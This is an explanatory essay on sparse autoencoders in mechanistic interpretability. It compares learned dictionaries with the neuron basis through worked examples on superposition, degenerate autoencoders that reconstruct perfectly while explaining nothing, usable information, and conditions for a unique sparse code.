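# Sparse Autoencoders and the Neuron Basis: When a Reconstruction Counts as an Explanation

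## Neurons, learned dictionaries and the quantities used to compare them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as Korean text, because a single number in the original list often does not. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers had applied them to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

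An activation vector's coordinates already describe it exactly, without any learning. At one place in the network, these coordinates are called neurons. A learned dictionary therefore has to offer something other than a faithful copy of the vector. The question is what it offers, and whether that advantage remains in a fair comparison with the neurons.

### One token in an MLP block

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each token position has a vector of d numbers, and every layer adds its result to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, through which layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. Each layer has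 an attention block, which moves information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately.

Write h for the residual-stream vector that reaches the MLP block at one token, leaving aside a normalisation step. The block computes

a = σ(W_in h + b_in)

y = W_out a + b_out

and the residual stream continues as h + y.

Each row of the matrix W_in holds the weights of one neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of h and adds an offset from b_in. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each sum separately. In the simplest case σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result a is the MLP hidden layer, and a neuron is one coordinate of a. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The matrix W_out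 maps a back to d numbers. Neuron i contributes a fixed direction, column i of W_out, to the output y in proportion to its activation. An MLP block therefore produces sums of fixed directions with varying weights, which is also the form of a learned dictionary.

Of these vectors, only a has coordinates with a special status. If the weighted sums in a hidden layer of two neurons are (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes changes what the network computes, so the neuron axes are a property of the network rather than a convention for describing it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis.

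The residual stream has no comparable preferred coordinates, before or after the block, because every operation that reads from it or adds to it does so through a matrix. One could rotate the stream, fold the opposite rotation into all those matrices, and get a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates. The same is true of the MLP output y, because W_out mixes the neurons' activations into the stream's coordinates.

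Trained models do not fit this argument perfectly. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Yet the loss barely changed when they rotated the stream of a closely related model whose normalisation step treats all directions alike, and models trained with random rotations built in did as well as the baseline. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each stored weight. Training can therefore make some coordinates of the residual stream distinctive even though the architecture gives them no special role.

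Researchers commonly train SAEs on the MLP output or the residual stream, where there are no neurons to compare with, only more or less arbitrary axes, so outperforming those axes is a weak test. A residual-stream dictionary can still be compared with MLP neurons on a common task, but the two describe different vectors, and part of any difference may come from the site. The hidden layer keeps its privileged basis in gated MLPs, which Barez and colleagues mention as the variant in Llama 3, because they multiply the output of σ by a second set of weighted sums coordinate by coordinate.

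### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron stands for, but the answer may not be simple. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that one is active gives little information about the input.

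One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions that are rarely active together. A feature here is a variable that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through about the smallest possible case of superposition. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each either 0 or 1, and a network has to store both in one number, s = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. If only f₁ is on, s is 1; if only f₂ is on, s is −1; and if neither is on, s is 0. A decoder that computes ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) recovers both features correctly in these three cases. It fails only when both features are on, which happens with probability p², because they cancel and s is again 0.

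With p = 0.01, the failure occurs once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder accounts for about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. A network that gave the whole dimension to f₁ and ignored f₂ would fail once in 100 inputs. Sharing the dimension works well only if the features are rare and the decoder is nonlinear. The best linear decoder recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The shared coordinate is a simple example of polysemanticity, because it responds to two unrelated features.

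Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress synthetic features into too few dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. With five features, two dimensions and all features active most of the time, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, that is, usually zero, the networks began to store more of them than they had dimensions. In runs with twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared as opposed pairs, like f₁ and f₂ above. These were toy networks, and the paper says it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real ones.

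Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles in two dimensions and rotate both 45 degrees away from the neuron axes. Each neuron now responds to both features, but there are no more features than dimensions, the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating the axes back recovers the original values. A change of axes would remove this kind of polysemanticity without adding more directions.

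Bricken and colleagues describe another way a neuron can come to respond to more than one feature. They consider a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts its own next token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron that fires for two, even though the model has no superposition.

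Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They add that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. If so, an interpretable dictionary is not by itself evidence that the network represents more features than it has neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions that are seldom active together, one can try to learn them from the activations alone. This approach comes from vision research. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a model to reconstruct natural images from a learned set of elements, using only a few at a time. The learned elements were localised, oriented and selective for spatial scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex.

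An SAE does the same with activation vectors in place of images. Let x be the vector under study, of length n; it may be the MLP hidden layer, the MLP output or the residual stream, and a careful account always specifies which. An SAE with m hidden units computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training adjusts its weights so as to minimise, on average over a large number of tokens,

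loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The encoder matrix W_enc has m rows and n columns, and b_enc is a list of m offsets. The vector z holds the activations of the m hidden units, or latents. Column i of the decoder matrix W_dec is the decoder direction of latent i, and the m columns make up the dictionary. The vector b_dec is a constant that the decoder adds on every input. The reconstruction x̂ is b_dec plus the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by the activation of its latent.

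The first term of the loss is the squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations and λ is a weight the experimenter chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't be used to minimise it. Experimenters also usually hold every decoder direction at length 1. Without this constraint, training could lower the penalty without switching any latents off, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate.

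Usually m is larger than n, often much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons in the MLP hidden layer of a one-layer transformer, and studied the SAE with 4,096 latents most closely. They call the latents "features", as many papers do. It is safer to use separate words for the units an SAE learns and the variables the network represents, because whether the two coincide is in dispute.

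The encoder is deliberately weak. Finding the sparsest combination of dictionary directions that yields a given x is a hard search problem, and conventional dictionary learning runs an optimisation for each input. An SAE uses only one matrix multiplication and one ReLU. Bricken and colleagues preferred this partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot read from its activations, whereas an SAE is structured much like an MLP layer and should have similar power.

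In the example with two features in one number, suppose an SAE has two latents, with encoder weights 1 and −1, decoder weights 1 and −1, and no offsets. Then z₁ = ReLU(s), z₂ = ReLU(−s), and z₁ − z₂ = s on every input, so the reconstruction is perfect, with at most one latent active at a time. But when both features are on, s is 0 and both latents are 0, so the SAE misses both features even though the reconstruction is still perfect. The loss compares x̂ with x and has no term for the features, which are unknown in a real network.

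### L0, explained variance and the newer designs

Two numbers accompany most SAE results. L0 is the average number of latents that are active, meaning nonzero, on an input. In the example just given, with p = 0.01, it is about 0.02, since a latent fires only when exactly one of the features is on. Explained variance is the share of the variance of the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

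explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction gives 1. A reconstruction that ignored the input and always returned x̄ would give 0. Some papers report the remainder instead, under the name of fraction of variance unexplained.

Explained variance and L0 mean little separately, because an explained variance of 0.9 with 20 active latents is a different achievement from 0.9 with 500. The full neuron basis has an explained variance of 1 by definition, and its L0 depends on the nonlinearity. ReLU sets many neurons to exactly zero, while smoother functions such as GELU leave nearly all of them nonzero. To make neurons and latents more comparable, one can keep only the k largest neuron activations and set the rest to zero. The neurons then have an L0 of at most k and generally a reconstruction error, as an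 SAE does.

Explained variance also weights directions by how much the activations vary along them, which may not match how much later layers depend on them. A small error in an important direction can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Researchers therefore often also replace x with x̂ in the network and measure how the predictions change. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists several versions of this test, including one that measures the rise in the language model's loss.

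Several newer designs control sparsity by other means than the L1 penalty, and three of them recur in the experiments:

- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of W_enc x + b_enc for each input and sets the others to zero.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the B × k largest entries across a batch of B inputs, so that k is only an average and some inputs can use more latents than others; after training, a fixed threshold takes over.
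- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged and sets all others to zero.

All three can leave the size of an active latent unchanged, whereas the L1 penalty pulls it towards zero. Barez and colleagues judge that no variant is best in all circumstances.

A transcoder resembles an SAE but has a different training target. It takes the vector that enters the MLP block and is trained to match the block's output, y in the notation above. An SAE reconstructs the activations at one site, while a transcoder, as Shi and colleagues put it, extends the reconstruction to the computation of a sublayer. The transcoder has more hidden units than the MLP, but few are active at once. Like a neuron, each of its latents takes a weighted sum of the block's input, applies a nonlinearity and adds a fixed direction to the output. Transcoder latents and neurons are therefore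 unusually easy to compare, because they are two sets of intermediate variables for the same step.

### What a dictionary could offer beyond neurons

Neurons represent a layer's activations exactly, so a learned dictionary has to be better in some other way. There are three possible advantages, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

The most familiar advantage claimed for sparse autoencoder latents is that they are easier to interpret than neurons. People, or language models standing in for them, may be able to say more accurately when a latent is active than when a neuron is. The usual measure is an automated interpretability score. A language model writes a description of the unit from examples, and the score measures how well that description predicts where the unit is active on other text. This covers only how the unit's activity relates to the input. As Shi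 and colleagues point out, the network may not use a feature even if it can be described well in words.

A dictionary might also match the computation more closely, meaning that its latents correspond to variables that later layers act on. Neurons start with an advantage here, because the network applies its nonlinearity to them one at a time. To show that latents do better, one has to change a latent and check that the output moves as the latent's description predicts. Bricken and colleagues required a unit's downstream effects to agree with the interpretation of when it is active, and the units together to account for a significant part of what the MLP layer does. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on six levels. The lowest requires only that some decoder can read the feature from the activations, and the highest requires the account to predict the network's behaviour in cases it was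 not fitted to. They place successful substitution well below the top, because a reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

A dictionary can also be judged by its usefulness, meaning whether it improves results on a task that somebody cares about. Examples include sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few units suffice to classify a labelled concept, steering a model's output, and finding a concept that nobody had thought to look for. A dictionary could succeed at such tasks even if its latents corresponded to nothing in the network's own computation. It must also be compared with other methods, such as a classifier trained on labelled examples, and may do worse than those even if it does better than the neurons.

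## Autoencoders that reconstruct perfectly and explain nothing

A low reconstruction error does not establish any of these three advantages. One can set the weights of an autoencoder by hand so that it reconstructs its input perfectly but adds nothing to what we could already learn from the neurons. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) point out in *Autoencoders*, a chapter of their deep learning textbook, that even an ordinary autoencoder can learn to copy its input without extracting anything useful about the data if it has too much capacity.

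The traditional safeguard is a narrow code. An autoencoder that passes 512 numbers through 20 hidden units can't copy them all, so it has to exploit regularities in the data. With a linear decoder and squared error, it learns the same subspace as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. An SAE relies on sparsity instead of a narrow code.

### Copying the neurons, and rotating the copy

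Take an activation vector x of length n and an SAE with 2n latents, two for each coordinate:

z_i⁺ = ReLU(x_i)

z_i⁻ = ReLU(−x_i)

x̂_i = z_i⁺ − z_i⁻

If x_i is 3, the two latents are 3 and 0, and their difference is 3. If x_i is −4, they are 0 and 4, and the difference is −4. The reconstruction is exact for every vector, including vectors that the network never produces. The decoder has twice as many directions as the space has dimensions, and each has length 1, as the usual constraint requires.

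When x is the MLP hidden layer, each latent is half a neuron: one latent carries the neuron's positive values and the other its negative values. If the layer uses ReLU, the negative halves never fire, and the remaining n latents simply are the neurons. A polysemantic neuron becomes an equally polysemantic latent. (Raw neurons make a serious enough competitor that researchers have scored them on a benchmark built for SAEs.)

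The same trick works in any other set of axes. Let Q be a rotation, that is, a matrix whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it. An SAE can rotate the vector, split each new coordinate into its positive and negative halves, and rotate back:

x̂ = Qᵀ(ReLU(Qx) − ReLU(−Qx)) = QᵀQx = x.

The reconstruction error is zero for every rotation Q, even one drawn at random, which would make each latent an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons. For the 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied, Q has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free parameters, and none of them affects the error. Reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to choose any one of the neuron basis, a learned basis or a random basis over the others. The case for the neuron axes has to rest on their being a privileged basis.

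Capping the number of active latents does not settle the choice either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) contains a proof for about the simplest data imaginable, activations that all lie along one direction v, so that x = av for some number a. Infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct such data perfectly, and two of them can have almost unrelated dictionaries. For positive a, the construction uses two latents with the decoder directions

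d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u

d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u,

where u is at right angles to v. Both latents take the value a/(2 cos θ), so the parts along u cancel and the parts along v add up to av. Two mirror-image latents handle negative a.

If cos θ is 0.1, each decoder direction is 84 degrees away from v, the only direction in the data, and each latent has an activation of 5a. A second SAE can replace u with a direction u′ that is perpendicular to both u and v. It reconstructs the data equally well, although its active decoder directions have a cosine of only 0.01 with those of the first. An L1 penalty, which TopK training does not use, would count against both SAEs, because the activations in each add up to 10a, while a single latent along v would have an activation of only a.

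Even with a fixed dictionary, an input's code may not be unique. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs two encoders that share a dictionary and satisfy the same limit on active latents and the same bound on reconstruction error, but activate different latents for some inputs.

Training can also produce something like the rotated copy. Gao and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an SAE allowed k active latents could simply learn the k directions of greatest variance and use them all the time. This solution becomes competitive as k approaches the number of dimensions. In SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions, they found many latents that were active on a large share of inputs, starting at around k = 256 and especially at k = 512. The latents at k = 512 also seemed to them noticeably harder to interpret.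 Mean squared error alone would not have revealed the problem, because a principal-component solution can keep that error low.

### One latent for each training vector

Requiring extreme sparsity rules out both copies, because they use many latents at once, but it still allows another solution that explains nothing.

Suppose the training data are N different vectors x₁, …, x_N, all of length 1, and let c be the largest cosine between any two of them. Give the SAE N latents, with

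z_i = ReLU(x_i · x − c) / (1 − c)

and let the decoder direction of latent i be x_i itself. On the training vector x_i, the product x_i · x is 1, so latent i is exactly 1. For every other training vector the product is at most c, so the offset keeps the latent at zero. The reconstruction is therefore x_i, with no error and one active latent.

No SAE could reconstruct these data perfectly with a lower L0 or L1. A nonzero vector needs at least one active latent, unless the decoder adds an offset. If the decoder directions have length 1, the activations must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct, which here is 1. Yet this SAE is just a list of the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the same degenerate case for an ordinary autoencoder, which could in principle have a single hidden unit whose value is the serial number of the training example.

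The equal lengths matter because a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, which can't always isolate a point. The point (2, 0) lies midway between (1, 1) and (3, −1), so any latent that is active on (2, 0) is also active on at least one of the other two. On a sphere, no point lies between others in this way. In the discussion below Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), one commenter observed that with unlimited width and data an SAE can reach perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity while discarding all the structure in the data. A reply pointed out that latents would also fire for nearby directions unless all inputs had the same magnitude.

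The list reconstructs held-out data poorly. Say c is 0.9 and a new unit vector has a cosine of 0.8 with its nearest neighbour in the training set. No latent fires, so the reconstruction is zero and the squared error is 1. If the data are centred on zero, the SAE then explains none of the variance. If the new vector instead has a cosine of 0.95 with one training vector and less than 0.9 with all the others, only the latent for that training vector fires, at 0.5, and the squared error is 0.30. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, mentions that checking reconstruction on held-out activations is common practice.

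Even large SAEs are too small to give every training vector its own latent. The widest one that Bricken and colleagues trained had one latent for every 61,000 training vectors. In practice, the worry is that latents stand for frequent inputs or frequent combinations of features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) give a small example in *Interpretability as Compression*. Features A and B are each either on or off. An SAE can have one latent for each, or it can have three, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The reconstruction error is the same, but with three latents, no two are ever active together. If each feature is on in 10 per cent of inputs and both are on in 4 per cent, L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Minimising L0 without regard to width favours such changes until only one latent is active on each input, which Ayonrinde and colleagues liken to nearest-neighbour search.

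They also observed the tendency in training. They fitted SAEs of different widths to MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and compared settings that reached the same error on test images. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits. Very wide and sparse ones learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and those in between learned strokes that could belong to several digits. Because their test errors were equal, held-out error did not distinguish the SAEs that learned strokes from those that learned near-copies of digits. Held-out error can expose an SAE that has memorised its data and fails on new inputs, but a dense enough collection of examples will include something close to most new inputs. The identity and its rotations have no held-out error, since they reconstruct every input perfectly.

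One could instead limit the slopes of the encoder and decoder. In the list above, a latent rises with slope 1/(1 − c), which grows without limit as the training vectors get closer together. According to *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025), if the slopes of both networks are bounded, perfect reconstruction with the fewest active latents will generally recover the true number of dimensions along which the data vary locally. This result doesn't determine which directions the active latents should have.

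### A choice between two codes

The L1 penalty can still distinguish between solutions that reconstruction error treats alike. Imagine a gated MLP with two neurons, whose hidden layer can hold negative values, and suppose its activation is always one of two vectors, equally often:

5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

5 · (−0.8, 0.6) = (−4, 3)

The identity SAE uses both neurons for each vector, so L0 is 2 and L1 is 3 + 4 = 7. If we rotate the axes to point along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the vectors become (5, 0) and (0, 5), L0 falls to 1, and L1 falls to 5.

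| Code | Active latents on (3, 4) | L0 | L1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3 and 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Rotated axes | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Neurons, with decoder directions of length 10 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| All latents off | none | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |

The saving follows from an inequality that *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses in its analysis of sparse codes. If no entry of a code is negative, the sum of the entries is at least as large as the length of the code, and the two are equal only when at most one entry is nonzero. Rotation leaves the length at 5, so the L1 of a rotated code can lie anywhere between 5 and 7.07, and it reaches 5 only when a single latent is active. The L1 penalty therefore determines the axes, while the reconstruction term prevents the code from shrinking to zero. With every latent off, L1 would be zero, but the SAE could return only the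 average activation, (−0.5, 3.5), with a mean squared error of 12.5.

This works only if the decoder directions have a fixed length. Dividing all the latent activations by 10 and multiplying W_dec by 10 leaves x̂ unchanged, because each product of a latent activation and its decoder direction stays the same. The encoder can do its part by dividing its weights and offsets by 10. The neuron code's L1 is then 0.7, lower than the rotated code's 5, although the neuron code still uses two latents and describes the activations no better. A factor of 1,000 would reduce its L1 to 0.007. Without a constraint, the penalty would mostly measure how much training had shrunk the latent activations in this way.

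To close this loophole, Bricken and colleagues at first only reset each direction's length to 1 after every training step. They got a slightly lower loss by removing, before each step, the part of the update that would have changed a direction's length, so the optimiser no longer used updates that the reset would undo. TopK SAEs don't have the loophole, because dividing all activations by the same number doesn't change how many latents are active.

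The rotated code has one latent for each of the two data points, so it could equally be a list of the training data or evidence that the layer has two features, neither of which is a neuron. Compare it with a second SAE that has the same decoder directions d₁ and d₂ but stricter encoders, z_i = 5 · ReLU(d_i · x − 4). The two SAEs produce identical activations on (3, 4) and (−4, 3), so no measurement on those vectors can show whether an SAE has learned two reusable directions or memorised two points. They differ on a new vector, (0.4, 2.2), which is 2 units along d₁ plus 1 unit along d₂. The rotated code gives activations of 2 and 1 and reconstructs the vector exactly, while the stricter SAE gives 0 and 0 and fails to reconstruct it.

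### What it means to carry more information

Advocates of SAEs may be tempted to say that latents carry more information than neurons. In the technical sense this is impossible. The mutual information I(X; Y) between two variables is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality states that no function t can increase it:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so the latents can't hold more information than the activations do about the next token, the language of the text, the truth of a statement or anything else. If the reconstruction is exact, the decoder recovers the activations from the latents, so both hold the same information. If the reconstruction has an error, the latents may hold less. The dictionary summarises many activations, but it is also computed from activations and contains nothing that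 was not in them.

What a new code can improve is how easily the information can be read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They fix a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise (the negative log of the probability given to the true answer) that any rule in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest when it sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

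I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the data can increase this quantity. Their example is an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power can get the same information from the ciphertext as from the plain text, but an ordinary reader can learn almost nothing from the ciphertext about what the message says.

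For linear regression with a fixed noise level, usable information is the variance the regression explains, so neurons and latents are easy to compare. Suppose two features f₁ and f₂ are independent and nonnegative with equal variance, and the activation is f₁ · (0.6, 0.8) + f₂ · (−0.8, 0.6). If a reader can use only one unit to estimate f₁, the first neuron explains 36 per cent of the variance in f₁ and the second explains 64 per cent, while the rotated latent is f₁ itself and explains all of it. A reader who can combine both neurons linearly also gets 100 per cent, so the rotation doesn't help that reader. Whether a change of axes makes information more accessible depends on how many units the reader can use at once.

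People who interpret a network one unit at a time are restricted readers of this kind. Ayonrinde and colleagues count latents as interpretable only if a person can understand each one without keeping track of the others, because the number of pairs, and especially of larger sets, soon becomes too large for anyone to hold in mind.

An SAE's nonlinearity can also help a reader who is allowed to combine all the units. In the earlier example of two rare features stored in one number s, the latents ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) hold no more information than s, yet they let such a reader recover nearly all of each feature's variance instead of half. Researchers designed SAEs for this situation, and comparing them with a mere rotation is least fair here. The list of training vectors helps neither kind of reader much. Each of its latents identifies one example, so reading off a text's language would require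 a label for every latent.

### When a change of coordinates is a discovery

A defender of SAEs can accept all of this and answer that a change of coordinates is sometimes what we need. For example, a digital recording of a piano chord is a long list of air-pressure values, which the Fourier transform converts into the strengths of different frequencies. Apart from a scale factor, this is a change of axes like Q. It adds no information, because the pressure values already described the sound perfectly, but the notes of the chord now appear as separate groups of peaks, which we couldn't see in the pressure values.

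The reply is right in principle, but a random rotation of the recording is just as exact and doesn't reveal the notes. The frequencies explain the recording because they correspond to parts of the piano. Damping one string removes its peaks and leaves the others. The same frequencies also work for recordings that weren't used to choose them. A learned dictionary needs similar evidence. On text not used for fitting, its latents have to be easier to describe than neurons, or than the axes of an arbitrary dictionary of equal sparsity. A claim about how the network computes also has to be tested by changing a latent and checking the output.

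*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. If they also keep a fixed ratio, their sum always lies along a single direction, so one latent can reconstruct it perfectly.

Bricken and colleagues tried to supply evidence of the required kind for several latents, including one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script accounts for 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent is active. They also checked that the latent was not simply a copy of an unusually clean neuron. Its direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity is most similar to the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. They then subtracted the latent's contribution from the MLP hidden layer and ran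 the rest of the model, which became worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

The researchers acknowledge that an SAE trained on activations could pick up structure in the text that is irrelevant to what the network does. The subtraction test is evidence against that, because the SAE had no access to the model's output during training. A second transformer with a different random starting point provides weaker evidence. It yielded a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first latent's, but both transformers had learned from the same dataset, so the text could account for the match. The researchers also chose these latents for ease of analysis.

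Even in this favourable case, the latent's direction is a weighted sum of neurons, and anyone who knew the weights could run the same test in the neuron basis. The SAE helped by finding those weights without anyone having to specify Arabic as the target.

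## What sparsity can add: a unique code and a shorter description

Reconstruction alone doesn't determine which axes to use. There are two arguments that a sparsity constraint might lead to meaningful ones. The first is that, under certain conditions, only one sparse code fits the data, so an SAE that finds it has found the features underlying the data. The second is that a sparse code takes fewer bits to write down, and a short code with little error must have captured some regularity in the activations.

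### Three features in two dimensions

Take a gated MLP with two neurons, whose hidden layer can hold negative values. Suppose it stores three features as unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other:

v₁ = (0, 1)

v₂ = (0.87, −0.5)

v₃ = (−0.87, −0.5)

Any two of the feature directions v_1, v_2 and v_3 have a dot product of −½, and the three sum to zero. Suppose an SAE has three latents without offsets, and v_i is both the encoder weights and the decoder direction of latent i. If only feature 1 is on, with strength a, the weighted sums are a, −a/2 and −a/2. ReLU sets the two negative sums to zero, so the latents are (a, 0, 0), the reconstruction is exact and L0 is 1.

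No pair of perpendicular axes can match this. At most one of the features can lie along an axis, since no two of them are perpendicular or opposite. If one does, it needs one coordinate and the others need two each, so L0 averages (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 5/3 when the features are equally common. The neuron axes reach this average because v₁ lies along the second neuron, while most rotations of them have an L0 of 2. The SAE here gives each feature its own unit, which no rotation of the neurons can do.

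It works less well when two features are on together. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, their weighted sums are each 1 − ½ = ½, so both latents have half the true strength and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Doubling the encoder weights would correct this, but a feature on its own would then be reconstructed at twice its true strength.

| True strengths | SAE latents | Sparsest exact code without negative entries |
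|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |

The last row comes from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to illustrate how features can vanish from an SAE's code. The SAE causes only part of that loss. Because the three directions add up to zero, a strength of 0.3 shared by all three features cancels out, and the activation is the same as strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce. No method could recover the missing 0.3 from the activation, but a better encoder could have returned (0.4, 0.2, 0).

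No choice of weights and offsets would let these three latents give the right values for every pair of features. A ReLU latent uses the same weighted sum w · x wherever it is active. To give the right value for feature 1 when it is paired with either feature 2 or feature 3, whatever their strengths, the latent needs w · v₁ = 1, w · v₂ = 0 and w · v₃ = 0. But v₁ = −v₂ − v₃, so the last two conditions force w · v₁ to be 0.

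O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder made of one matrix and one nonlinearity can't recover every sparse signal that is recoverable in principle. The proof covers signals with up to K active features, where K is at least 2, compressed into fewer dimensions than there are features. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap. In their tests with 16 features in 8 dimensions, encoders with additional layers predicted the true feature strengths better than the usual SAE encoder did.

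But a stronger encoder does not necessarily describe the network better. A neuron in a later MLP block also applies one weighted sum and one nonlinearity, so a single neuron can't separate the pairs correctly either. Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder weak partly for this reason.

Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact in the limit of extremely rare features. Their SAE uses the same weights in the encoder and decoder, with no offsets and no L1 penalty, and all feature directions must be at least 90 degrees apart. If there are as many latents as features, the best SAE is then unique except for the order of its latents. In that limit, almost every input with any feature on has exactly one on, so the theorem covers only the situation in the first row of the table. They also state that the feature directions are the best weights when features are less rare, but this can hold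 only if the weights have a fixed length. For example, if each of our three features is independently on in a tenth of inputs, always at strength 1, lengthening all the weights by 1 per cent lowers the error.

### When the sparsest code is unique

Signal processing researchers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which the dictionary is known and only the code has to be found. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, look for the sparsest way to write a signal as a combination of given vectors. With more vectors than dimensions, the signal can be written in infinitely many ways. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in a review, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, that the sparsest way can still be unique, and that efficient methods find it under conditions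 that are easy to check.

The best-known condition uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. A code with k nonzero entries is the only one that sparse if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To prove this, suppose two different codes with at most k entries each give the same vector. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the corresponding directions sum to zero when weighted by those entries. We can divide by the entry largest in magnitude to write its direction d as a sum of at most 2k − 1 other directions, with weights no larger than 1 in magnitude. Taking the dot product with d gives 1 ≤ (2k − 1)μ, so a second code can exist only if k is at least (1 + 1/μ)/2.

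For the three features, μ is ½, so k must be less than 1.5 and the condition guarantees a unique code only when one feature is on. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritize consistent features, cites a related condition based on the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. The code is unique if the spark exceeds 2k. Our three vectors have a spark of 3, so this condition also guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

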